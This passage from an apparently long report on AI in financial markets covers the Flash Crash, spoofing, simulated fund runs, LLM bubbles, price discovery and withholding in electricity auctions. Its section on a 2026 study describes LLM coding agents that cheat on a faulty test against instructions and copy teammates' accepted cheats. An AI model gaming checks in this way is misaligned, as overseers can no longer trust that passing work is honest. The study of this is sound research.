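Other traders carried the fall into the share market by buying cheap E-minis and selling shares in the companies in the index. In that market, many market makers' automatic systems paused, as they were designed to do after a large price move. The market makers then had to decide whether the prices were real and whether their losses were within limits. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some widened their spreads, and a significant number withdrew completely.

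Some orders to sell at any price then met only the token bids that market makers posted to satisfy exchange rules, and a few shares sold for a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades but let less extreme ones stand. Many of the sell orders came from small investors who had left instructions to sell if the price fell to a certain level. Over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 still changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

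*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined E-mini trades from that day and the three before it, along with the accounts that made them. It found that the combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell. High-frequency traders tended to buy just before prices rose, often by taking the last offers at the old price. They followed the same pattern during the crash as on the calmer days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour.

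The fast programs contributed to the crash without malfunctioning or adopting a new strategy; the market around them had changed. This supports the argument that lawful programs can collectively cause harm while each works as intended. However, the selling program had not learned its strategy, and the studies do not identify any program that had.

It is less clear that learning programs would have made the crash worse, because a profit objective would discourage one of the behaviours behind it and encourage another. The selling rule was bad for the company, which sold many contracts at very low prices. A program rewarded for getting a good price would probably learn to slow down as buyers disappeared. Withdrawing was sensible for a market maker, however, and a program trained on profit would learn to do it too, perhaps sooner.

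### Navinder Sarao and the dispute over causes

The 2010 report did not attribute the crash to manipulation. But in April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures in London, and alleged for the first time that manipulation had contributed to the crash. According to the CFTC (2015), Sarao had modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders, each at a different price. The software kept moving the orders so that they stayed at least three or four price steps above the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to buy. He allegedly used the software on more than 400 trading days.

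Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes the parallel civil case, in which he accepted a court order to pay more than $38 million. On the day of the crash, his software changed its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 of the contracts he offered traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million, or 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the book. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

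That is a narrower claim than causing the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a different paper called *The Flash Crash*, judged it very unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash, and found that the staff report's account fitted the data. They wrote before he pleaded guilty, but his plea established what he did without showing how much it contributed to the crash. The timing also counts against a large role. Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest fall began, and cancelling sell orders should, if anything, have raised the price. He also used the same software on hundreds of other days without a crash. His orders could still have deterred buyers earlier in the afternoon, when offers to buy were already shrinking.

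The selling program cannot be the whole explanation either. It sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 afterwards, while the price was mostly rising. Long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, so over half of that selling came from others in that group. Researchers have also disagreed about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only waited for buyers to accept its price, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were for immediate sale.

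In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer a further explanation: the traders who normally keep prices in line across markets stopped doing so, so a large seller in one market could reach only the buyers in that market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the shares whose prices first drifted apart between exchanges were also the first to crash. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had written in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and the later evidence mostly supports this.

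Sarao's spoofing was misuse in the sense used earlier, while the company's program did what its owner had asked. Both put downward pressure on the same price on the same afternoon. Regulators took almost five years to charge anyone with deception, even though exchanges record which account places each order.

### Learning to abandon a sound fund

A run on a fund is another kind of correlated selling. In the simulated fund that Anand and colleagues studied, each investor decided whether to withdraw. If the economy was weak enough, the fund would fail whatever they did, and if it was strong enough, the fund could survive even if they all left. In between, its survival depended on how many stayed. The LLM investors were unpredictable in this middle range, while the Q-learners withdrew even from funds that could survive.

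Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learners' behaviour to the "hot stove effect", which they illustrate with Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Withdrawing always brings a small payment, while staying sometimes brings nothing. Each failure lowers a program's estimate of what staying earns, and once the program switches to withdrawing, it rarely gets the good results that would correct the estimate. In the middle range, its withdrawal also makes failure more likely for those still invested.

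This is much the same learning error as the over-pruning in noisy trading markets, but there the traders who all became too cautious earned more at the expense of others. Here the investors all lose, so the programs' owners have a strong reason to fix the problem. An investor who has withdrawn can often see afterwards whether the fund survived, and a programmer could use that result to update the estimate for staying.

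The LLM investors did not learn from past payments, so earlier failures could not make them more likely to withdraw. The hard part was predicting what the others would do. In the middle range, each investor's best choice is to do what the others do, and economic theory does not determine whether they will all stay or all withdraw. Anand and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that identical models with identical instructions had made different predictions about each other.

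Giving each LLM its own slightly inaccurate reading of the economy made their beliefs more alike, and they acted alike, as theory predicts. An investor with a terrible reading withdraws whatever the others do. One with a slightly better reading expects some of the others to have seen terrible ones, so it leans towards withdrawing too. The same reasoning, starting from excellent readings, favours staying invested. This leaves a single cut-off, with investors withdrawing below it and staying above it. The Q-learners ignored the readings because their past losses had already determined their actions.

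The private readings made the LLMs more predictable but not more varied. If the economy slipped just below the cut-off, investors who reasoned this way would tend to leave at the same time. The experiment therefore suggests that the type of AI affects how a run starts, but it can't be used to estimate how often real funds would suffer one.

### Bubbles among language models

Correlated buying can be as damaging as correlated selling. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) filled simulated markets with LLM agents to see whether they would create bubbles. Most markets had 20 copies of one model, and each agent started with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each period, a share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, averaging 0.7, while cash earned 5 per cent interest. Since 14 units of cash also earned 0.7, a share was always worth 14. The agents knew the dividend odds, and the researchers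 bought back all the shares at a fixed price after 20 periods.

Averaged over all the models, the price rose well above 14 and then fell, as it often does in experiments with people. But the models differed enormously. The table gives the typical gap between the price and 14, calculated from the average squared errors that Ouyang and Sui report.

| Model used by all 20 agents | Typical gap from the true value of 14 |
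|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |

The agents tended to expect recent price changes to continue. After a 10 per cent rise, they forecast about 6 per cent more over the following ten periods than they otherwise would have. People make the same mistake but often don't act on it, because they are busy or unsure. The LLM agents followed their forecasts much more closely when trading. Ouyang and Sui suggest that this is because a model writes down its forecast just before it chooses its orders, and what it has written influences what it writes next. During bubbles, the agents often wrote in their notes that shares were overpriced and that they planned to sell to someone else later.

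Mixing two models in one market often produced a smaller bubble than the worse model produced alone, but in some pairings the bubble was about as bad. Diversity helps only if the sensible traders have enough money and shares to hold the price down, which was harder in this market because short selling was banned.

Prompts that told all the agents to follow trends made bubbles larger, and prompts that told them to focus on value made them smaller. Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require value-focused prompts. This works well when everyone can calculate that a share is worth 14, but nobody can give a real trading agent an equivalent figure for the assets it trades.

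However, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found, in Ouyang and Sui's summary, that LLMs trade more rationally than people. The models in the table are also old by late 2026, and the newer versions of both Llama and Gemini priced shares far better than the older ones. That improvement is encouraging, but it also means that a supplier's update could simultaneously change how every agent built on its model trades. The behaviour might not carry over to real markets, since the models' training text probably includes descriptions of this famous type of experiment.

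### Cheating that spreads between agents

LLM agents may also copy each other's methods. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one of the automatic tests wrongly rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass that test. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

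Only 7 per cent of agents running on one OpenAI model cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted then cheated themselves. Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop the cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected.

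Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and placed one cheating agent in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated.

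The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

These were programming tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about markets. Agents at rival firms can't normally read each other's records, but agents within one firm might. If one of them broke a trading rule profitably and passed the automatic checks, the others could learn to do the same from its record. The breach would then spread through the firm, which is a different problem from lawful programs that happen to sell together. It would affect the whole market only if the firm was very large or if many firms shared a record.

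### What fund filings show

Simulations can't show whether real funds that use AI already trade alike. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, looked for evidence in the documents that US investment firms have to file. They used an AI classifier to sort the brochures of 1,067 firms by whether the firm said it used AI to research or choose investments. After settling some disputed cases, they counted 163 firms that did.

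They then compared pairs of funds whose managers both disclosed using AI with pairs in which neither did, allowing for fund size and how similar their shareholdings were. They also measured how much funds sold the same shares in three turbulent periods. For each share a fund owned, they calculated the proportion of other funds in its group, weighted by size, that had sold it heavily.

| How funds disclosing AI differed from the rest | Estimate | 95% interval |
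|---|---|---|
| Correlation of returns (transformed scale) | −0.140 | −0.317 to 0.037 |
| Shared selling, March 2020 | +1.6 points | −1.0 to 6.8 |
| Shared selling, August 2024 | +4.1 points | −0.3 to 6.8 |
| Shared selling, April 2025 | +3.3 points | −1.6 to 6.3 |

On the ordinary correlation scale, the first estimate means that if the returns of two funds without AI had a correlation of 0.80, those of two similar funds with AI would have a correlation of about 0.74. The interval runs from 0.65 to 0.81, so the data fit either a considerable drop or a very slight rise. They do not support the idea that funds disclosing AI generally move together more.

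The results on shared selling are less reassuring. All three estimates suggest more of it, but each interval includes zero. The study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about six percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

The labels are the weakest part of the study. Meng and Chen had another model, Qwen3-235B, sort the same extracts by the same rule, and its labels often differed from the first classifier's. With Qwen3-235B's labels, the drop in correlation was twice as large and the interval excluded zero, but with a smaller Qwen model's labels, the interval again included zero. Firms may also use AI without mentioning it, or mention it mainly to attract customers, and either would blur any real difference between the groups. The brochures are also current, so a firm that adopted AI in 2025 counts as an AI firm in March 2020.

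Meng and Chen also checked whether investors' portfolios had become more alike in general. Among 1,556 large investors, the average similarity between two portfolios rose by 67 per cent from 2013 to 2025. When shares in the ten largest companies were excluded, it rose by only 13 per cent. The increase therefore comes much more from a few giant companies than from any common model for picking shares across the whole market.

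### Whether AI could make positions more varied

AI could reduce correlation if it helped firms find different things to buy. Meng and Chen cite a 2026 study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, which found that hedge funds that disclosed using AI had less correlated returns than other funds, after allowing for market movements. Meng and Chen's own estimate agrees with this finding. Among the 100 traders in the first example, a drop in correlation from 0.1 to 0.05 would cut the typical net order from 33 units to 24.

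However, firms with different models can still make similar trades. The funds of 2007 did so even though each had built its own model. In the redemption experiment, LLM investors acted more alike after each received its own information. If a few suppliers provide most of the models, firms with separate brands and prompts may also be more alike than they appear.

Average correlation may also be a poor measure of crash risk, because funds that hold varied positions in ordinary months could still sell together in a crisis if they share lenders or have similar risk limits. Meng and Chen estimate lower correlation overall but more shared selling in turbulent periods. The differences are too uncertain to establish such a pattern, but they are a reason not to treat low correlation in calm markets as proof of safety.

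Regulators could test this if they knew when each firm started using a model, which supplier and version it used, which decisions the model influenced, and when people overruled it. Public filings contain almost none of this information.

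## Whether AI traders weaken price discovery

Traders who use the same models and data may all sell at the same time in a crisis. On ordinary days, they may also bring less information into the market than the same number of independent traders would. That would weaken price discovery, even if prices remained stable.

### What makes a price informative

Price informativeness is the share of the uncertainty about an asset's value that knowing the price removes:

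informativeness = 1 − (variance of value once the price is known) / (variance of value beforehand)

Suppose wheat will be worth $7 a bushel next year if harvests abroad fail and $5 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The price has an informativeness of 0 if it stays at $6 whatever happens abroad, and 1 if it moves to $7 or $5 as soon as the foreign harvests are decided.

A price can therefore be stable without being informative. A farmer can learn nothing about foreign harvests from the $6 price, because it never moves. If a rich dealer stood ready to buy or sell a million bushels at $6, the market would be very liquid, but the price would be just as uninformative. Speed matters less than it may seem, because a farmer who checks the price the next morning doesn't care whether it took a microsecond or a minute to reach $7.

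### Measuring it

Economists can't observe what a company is truly worth, so they check how well its share price predicts its later earnings. socialscience.international's *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?* explains one method, which forecasts earnings from the company's current accounts and counts the price as informative if adding it improves the forecast. If the accounts alone explained 40 per cent of the differences in companies' earnings three years later, and the accounts and price together explained 46 per cent, the price would add six percentage points.

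Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?*, applied a measure of this kind to US shares from 1960 to 2014 and found that prices became better at predicting earnings three to five years ahead, mainly for growth companies and those with many institutional shareholders. The result depends on the method, as an earlier version of the study had found no increase since 1960. Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022), in *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, found that the increase came from large growth companies, while the prices of small companies and of "value" companies, whose shares are cheap relative to their accounts, became no more informative or less so. Most of these data predate modern AI, so they can't show what AI traders do to prices.

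Another approach is to measure how quickly prices absorb news. If a share keeps rising for days after a good earnings report, the market has absorbed the report slowly, and anyone could have profited by buying on the first day. But a market can do well on this test and still have uninformative prices, for example because nobody investigates foreign harvests and so there is no news about them to absorb.

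### Why prices can't reveal everything

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that traders would stop paying for information if prices revealed all of it. In its model, some traders pay to learn part of what an asset is worth, and the rest see only the price. The asset's supply varies at random, so a high price may reflect good news or just low supply.

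Without that randomness, anyone could read the good news off the price, so those who had paid for it would stop. But once nobody paid, the price would contain no information and paying for news would be worthwhile again, so the market would never settle.

With randomness, traders buy information until the last buyer gains nothing by it. As long as some traders pay and others don't:

share of the informed traders' knowledge that the price reveals = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

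Here c is the cost of the information and a is how strongly traders dislike risk. The ratio n compares the part of the asset's uncertainty that traders can pay to resolve with the part that nobody can. If n is 1:

| a × c | Share revealed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 18% |
| 0.20 | 51% |
| 0.10 | 78% |
| 0.05 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 98% |

This is a good reason to expect AI to make prices more informative. If a language model halves the cost of studying a company, taking a × c from 0.20 to 0.10, the price reveals more than three-quarters of what informed traders know, up from half.

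The formula does not include the amount of noise because two effects cancel exactly in this model. More noise makes prices less informative, but it also hides informed traders better and raises their profits, so more people pay for information. If AI systems replaced careless human traders, the reduction in noise alone would therefore not make prices more informative, because fewer traders would pay for research.

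AI traders could make the market thinner. Grossman and Stiglitz found that trading falls to zero as noise disappears, and that markets with very revealing prices tend to be thin because the traders hold nearly the same beliefs. Prices could therefore become more informative while the market becomes less able to absorb a large order.

### The private value of being first

Information can be valuable to a trader but worth nothing to anyone else. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes discovery, which reveals something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which reveals early what everyone will soon see anyway.

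In his example, everyone will have 200 bushels of corn next year if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims that pay one bushel in only one kind of weather. A good-weather claim costs 0.3 bushels of today's corn, and a bad-weather claim costs 0.5.

Someone who secretly learns that the weather will be good can sell their claim to 80 bushels of corn in bad weather for 40 bushels today. They can trade those 40 for claims to 133 more bushels in good weather, so they end up with 333 instead of 200. If everyone learned the forecast, the prices of the claims would change, but there would be no more corn to share and everyone would still have 200 bushels. Hirshleifer asked how much a community should pay for such a forecast and answered, "None at all!" His answer holds only if nobody can use the forecast to change what they grow.

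High-frequency trading is a modern example. When the price of a share-index future jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related shares at the old price become too cheap, and fast traders race to accept them before the market makers can cancel. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim blamed this race on the design of exchanges. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so one firm wins even if every firm sees the news at the same moment. Market makers charge a wider spread to cover their losses on these trades, and firms spend heavily on faster equipment.

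Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured the races using nine weeks of messages to and from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these messages included failed orders, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

| Races in FTSE 100 shares, or in the whole sample | Finding |
|---|---|
| Races per FTSE 100 share per day | 537 |
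| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |
| Cost to other trading | About 0.5 basis points |

Half a basis point is 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent, and that firms won about $5 billion a year from them in share markets worldwide. Getting a price a few microseconds sooner doesn't help anyone decide whether to build a factory. AI could add a slower race, in which firms use language models to try to interpret a company's report a second before their rivals.

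Cramton and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with an auction every tenth of a second, so that an order arriving slightly earlier would have no advantage. Aldridge objects that no new price can form between auctions. When Taiwan switched from auctions to continuous trading in 2020, liquidity and price efficiency improved for small and medium-sized companies but barely changed for large ones. Before the switch, though, Taiwan's auctions were five seconds apart, 50 times the interval Cramton and colleagues proposed, so its experience is weak evidence against their proposal.

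### If every trader learned only from past prices

If every speculator and market maker in the wheat market were an AI that used only past prices, the price would stay near $6 even if harvests abroad failed, because none of the programs would have data about harvests. The programs might detect that wheat tends to rise on Mondays, perhaps because of a pension fund's routine, and trade until the pattern disappeared. This would make the price harder to predict but no more informative about wheat.

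Some information would still reach the price. A flour mill might hear about the failed harvests from its suppliers and buy more futures than usual, and the programs could learn to follow its trades. Wheat futures also end in the delivery of real wheat, so their price has to approach $7 eventually. Shares have no delivery date, so their prices could stay wrong for much longer.

The programs could also fail to distinguish news from noise. If most sudden rises in their training data soon reversed, they would learn to sell after a rise. When the mill's buying pushed the price to $6.30, their selling would push it back to $6, and the price would then jump by a dollar when the harvest failure became public. If most rises had continued, the programs would learn to buy instead, and a hobbyist buying on a hunch could set off a price swing with no news behind it.

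Suppose some programs also study satellite images or crop reports. Each source is right 80 per cent of the time about whether foreign harvests have failed, and the price fully reflects whatever the programs learn.

| What the programs study | Possible prices | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Past prices only | $6.00 | 0% |
| Satellite images | $5.40 or $6.60 | 36% |
| The same satellite images, bought by two firms | $5.40 or $6.60 | 36% |
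| Satellite images and independent crop reports | $5.12, $6.00 or $6.88 | 53% |

A second firm that buys the same images as the first adds no new information to prices. Price discovery depends on how many independent sources the trading programs use between them, so prices could reflect little information in a market full of AI traders that all read the same data feed.

Price discovery also depends on traders recovering what they spend on data. Suppose a firm spends $2 million a year on satellite images, which show that harvests have probably failed. Wheat is now worth $6.60 a bushel on average, so the firm makes 60 cents on every bushel it buys at $6. If its own buying didn't move the price, it would need to buy about 670 contracts of 5,000 bushels each to cover the cost of the images. But if programs that study only prices detect its buying after 300 contracts and push the price up to $6.60,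 it makes just $900,000. It will probably stop buying images, and the other programs will then have nothing to copy. If AI made the images cheaper to analyse and cut the firm's total bill to $500,000, it would still make a profit.

AI therefore makes information cheaper to collect and easier to copy, and theory alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger. The best evidence for the copying problem comes from conventional algorithms. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018), Brian Weller measured how much of the price change associated with US companies' earnings announcements happened beforehand. If a share rises by $10 in total, $7 of it before the announcement, traders have probably worked out much of the news for themselves. Weller found that for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading, prices contained 9 to 13 per cent less information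 before announcements. The algorithms may have spread available information efficiently while making it less profitable to find new information.

### Evidence that learning programs improve prices

Other evidence on algorithmic trading is more favourable. Aldridge cites a 2011 study by Terrence Hendershott and colleagues, which found that algorithmic trading made quotes more informative, and a 2014 study by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues, which found that high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. Ji, one of the economists behind the collusion experiments, thinks AI's ability to analyse large amounts of data could make markets considerably more efficient. He also warns that prices could become less informative if a few firms dominate AI. Collusion like that in his experiments would have the same effect.

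*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) tested deep-learning traders in a simulated market for ten US shares, using investors' actual holdings from 1982 to 2021 to make it realistic. Most of the money belonged to a simulated investor whose demand depended on company characteristics, such as profitability, and on changing sentiment that other traders could not observe directly. The characteristics and the sentiment both tended to return to normal levels, which made price changes partly predictable.

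The AI traders used neural networks instead of a Q-learning table. Each saw the company's data and the share's price before its own trades, then chose how much of its money to put into the share for one period. Gufler and colleagues compared them with ideal traders who had the same data but also knew exactly how the market worked. The table shows the most crowded case, in which five traders together had money equal to 10 per cent of the share's market value.

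| | No such traders | Five AI traders | Five ideal traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of price variation predictable from public information | 13% | About 8% | About 5% |
| Change in volatility | | −3.1% | −4.6% |
| Price fall if the supply of shares temporarily rises by 1% | 1.000% | 1.005% | 0.849% |

The AI traders made the market more efficient and slightly calmer, though less so than the ideal traders did. They barely helped absorb the extra supply. The ideal traders bought the cheap shares because they knew the price would recover. The AI traders bought much less because they responded as if the other investor's mood had worsened, which would mean a slower and less complete recovery.

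Gufler and colleagues conclude that markets with AI traders can become more efficient while providing less liquidity than theory predicts. The comparison with ideal traders supports this, but there is little evidence that the AI traders made liquidity worse than it would have been without them. The difference between 1.005 and 1.000 per cent is tiny, and smaller than the variation between shares. The number of shares also stayed fixed during training, so the programs had no practice with temporary increases in supply and might have handled them better if they had.

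The AI traders also made it harder for each other to learn, because each one's random exploration moved the prices the others were learning from. In the crowded case, they earned about 3 percentage points less per period than the ideal traders. Learning alongside other explorers lowered their earnings by about 1 point, and the difficulty of working out the best response to the other programs lowered them by 2.9 points. They gained back about 0.9 points because their rivals left more opportunities unused. Gufler and colleagues therefore recommend testing a program on its own in a simulated market that reacts to its orders before testing it alongside other learning programs, as Hall proposed.

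The experiment measured efficiency only for public information, which every trader received for free. It is good evidence that AI can make better use of existing data, but it didn't test whether anyone would still pay to collect new data.

### How bad prices misdirect investment

An uninformative price does damage when people act on it. Suppose a farmer could grow extra wheat at a cost of $6.30 a bushel. If satellite images show that harvests abroad have probably failed and the price rises to $6.60, she plants it and makes 30 cents a bushel on average. If the price stays at $6 because nobody has looked at the images, she leaves the field empty and misses that profit. If noise traders push the price to $6.60 when wheat is still worth $6 on average, she plants and loses 30 cents a bushel on average, unless she has already sold her crop at the higher price, in which case the buyer bears the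 loss.

Hirshleifer's corn example shows why a few well-informed traders may not prevent this kind of waste. Suppose everyone can give up one bushel today to plant either a crop that yields 25 extra bushels in good weather or one that yields 24 in bad weather. At the original prices, the good-weather crop is worth 7.5 bushels of today's corn and the bad-weather crop is worth 12, so everyone plants for bad weather.

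Someone who secretly knows that the weather will be good does the same, because they can sell their bad-weather crop in advance for 12 bushels even though it will be worthless. Everyone plants the right crop only when the information becomes public and bad-weather claims become worthless. An AI trader that profits from a forecast therefore helps farmers only to the extent that its trading, or a later announcement, changes the price they see.

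Evidence that real companies respond to prices in this way is moderately strong. Bai and colleagues found that share prices had become better predictors of how much companies invest, and investment a better predictor of their later earnings. Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang found in *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price* (2007) that companies' investment followed their share prices more closely when those prices appeared to contain more private information. This suggests that managers learn from share prices. But managers and traders may also be responding to the same facts, and a high share price makes it easier to raise money for investment even if the price is wrong.

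The effect of AI is much less certain. Farboodi found that investors process far more data about large growth companies than about small ones, and MIT Sloan reports that this puts small companies at a disadvantage in raising money. AI could widen the gap if traders use it on the shares where they can invest the most. It could also narrow the gap, since a language model can read the filings of thousands of small companies that no analyst has time to cover.

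Price discovery also depends on the kind of information AI finds. Olivier Dessaint, Laurent Frésard and Thierry Foucault found that when analysts gained access to alternative data, such as social media posts about companies, their short-term earnings forecasts improved but their long-term forecasts became worse. A factory may operate for decades, so better forecasts of next quarter's sales do little to make up for worse forecasts of demand in ten years.

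## Market power in commodity and electricity trading

People use up wheat, gas and electricity, unlike shares, so someone who controls enough of the supply can create a shortage and charge more for what is left. Economists call the ability to do this profitably market power.

### Why physical goods are different

Storing wheat or gas takes space and money, and storing electricity on a large scale takes expensive batteries. Delivery can also be a problem for holders of futures contracts. On 20 April 2020, the US contract for oil delivered in May closed at minus $37.63 a barrel. Holders were soon due to collect oil in Cushing, Oklahoma, where hardly anyone had room left to store it, so they paid others to take over the contracts.

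Supply and demand are often slow to adjust too. A power station takes years to build, and a hospital can't wait until tomorrow for its electricity. Staff at the AEMC, the commission that writes the rules for Australia's main electricity market, think these features make that market prone to collusion. The ten largest companies generated nearly 80 per cent of the market's electricity in 2023, and they bid against each other every five minutes. When power lines are full, a plant can also have temporary local market power because distant rivals can't reach its customers.

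### Corners, squeezes and withholding

A trader corners a market by buying most of the goods available for delivery, along with contracts that oblige other people to deliver them. In a hypothetical example, a trader buys 2,000 wheat contracts, covering 10 million bushels, at $6 a bushel. The warehouses that the exchange accepts for delivery hold 9 million bushels, and the trader buys 7 million of those, also at $6. The sellers of the contracts can find only 2 million bushels to deliver. They have to buy back their contracts for the other 8 million, and the trader can set the price. At $8 a bushel, the trader makes $16 million on those contracts.

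A squeeze is similar, but the trader uses a large holding of contracts to take advantage of a shortage that has another cause, such as a flood that stops the grain barges, without having bought up the goods. In withholding, suppliers keep back goods they could sell for more than it costs to produce them, to raise the price of the rest.

Ordinary stockholding, such as storing wheat from the harvest until spring, takes goods off the market for a while but steadies supply. One way to distinguish it from withholding goods to raise prices is to ask whether the trade would still be profitable if the trader were too small to affect the price. A merchant could make money by storing a single sack until spring, but a farmer with two sacks would gain nothing by keeping one back to make the other more expensive.

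This test is hard to apply to batteries, because an investigator who sees only an owner's bids can't tell whether she is holding stock or withholding it. An owner who turns down $100 now because she expects $150 at seven o'clock is holding stock. If she expects only $70 later and still turns down $100, she may be withholding.

### How withholding pays in a power auction

Many wholesale electricity markets use an auction in which every accepted seller gets the price of the highest accepted offer. In the example below, buyers need 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour.

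| Owner | Capacity | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 60 MW | $20 |
| Rivals | 30 MW | $30 |
| Firm A | 20 MW | $40 |
| Rivals | 40 MW | $90 |

If everyone offers electricity at cost, the auction accepts the two cheapest plants and 10 MW from A's more expensive plant, so the price is $40. If A withholds that plant, the last 10 MW has to come from the rivals' $90 plant, and the price rises to $90. A can earn even more by offering its more expensive plant at $89.99, just below the rivals' offer. Economists call this economic withholding, whereas keeping the plant out of the auction is physical withholding.

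| | All offers at cost | A withholds its dearer plant | A offers it at $89.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 | $90 | $89.99 |
| A's profit | $1,200 | $4,200 | About $4,700 |
| Rivals' profit | $300 | $1,800 | About $1,800 |
| Buyers pay | $4,000 | $9,000 | About $9,000 |

When A withholds the plant, buyers pay $5,000 more. A gets $3,000 of this and its rivals get $1,500 without doing anything. The other $500 is wasted on running a more expensive plant than necessary.

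A profits because its 60 MW of cheap capacity earns the higher auction price. A firm that owned only the $40 plant would gain nothing by withholding it, which is why this kind of auction works well when every seller is small. A would also gain nothing if it had already sold its 60 MW at a fixed price, because the higher auction price would not apply to that electricity.

A has more power than the table shows. Its rivals can produce only 70 MW, so buyers need at least 30 MW from A whatever it charges. If A offered everything at $1,000, it would sell 30 MW and make a profit of $29,400. Economists call a supplier in this position pivotal. In Texas, the Independent Market Monitor's *2024 State of the Market Report* (2025) found market power of this kind in 90 per cent of the hours with higher demand. That figure measures how often a supplier could have raised the price, not how often one did.

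Withholding should be much easier to learn than the strategies in earlier sections, even though changes in demand and rivals' offers would slow learning in a real market. A program that tried it once would raise its profit from $1,200 to $4,200 within the hour, without help from rivals or trend followers. It would also have frequent chances to learn, since Australia's market holds 288 auctions a day. The bond-selling program in the earlier example needed about six years of trading to detect the benefit of causing slumps.

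### Learning programs in a simulated power market

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, had reinforcement learning programs run four power plants on a small simulated grid. Each program set how steeply its offers rose above its true cost. It received data on its own output and profit and on prices across the grid, but not on its rivals' offers. The 18 settings combined three levels of demand, three degrees of difference between the plants' costs, and power lines with or without limits on how much they could carry. Training in each setting lasted 100,000 auctions, equivalent to about 11 months of auctions in Australia's electricity market.

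The plants could produce 157 MW in total and demand never exceeded 96 MW, so any three plants could meet demand when the lines had unlimited capacity. Prices then generally ended up only modestly above the competitive level. Mark-ups were much larger when line capacity was limited, especially when demand was high and the plants had similar costs.

To test whether the programs were colluding, the researchers looked more closely at three of the settings with line limits. They forced one program to bid for immediate profit and watched how the others reacted. In a separate test, they had the programs take turns switching to whatever bid paid best at that moment.

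| Demand | Cost differences | Did rivals punish the deviating program? | Did profits end up lower after all switched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Large | Yes | Generally |
| Low | Medium | Yes, mainly two of the three | Yes |
| Medium | Large | No | No clear pattern |

The results in the two low-demand settings are consistent with tacit collusion. In the third setting, the programs seem to have charged high prices simply because the full power lines protected them from competition.

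Even in the low-demand settings, collusion explained only part of the high bids. When the researchers retrained the programs with almost no memory and little concern for future profit, the punishment disappeared, but the bids did not consistently fall. Prices in this market might therefore stay high even if a regulator prevented collusion.

The researchers had chosen suspicious settings, so the two-out-of-three result does not show how common collusion would be. Demand and costs also never changed within a setting, which made coordination easier. Each program bid alone, but the training method could use information about the whole market, which competing firms would not normally share.

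### Battery bidding software in Australia

Every large battery in Australia's main market uses a bidding platform, according to RenewEconomy, an energy news site. The software forecasts prices, schedules charging and discharging, and submits bids. A good platform can be worth a lot, since an average 100 MW battery earned A$15 million in 2024, according to WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*.

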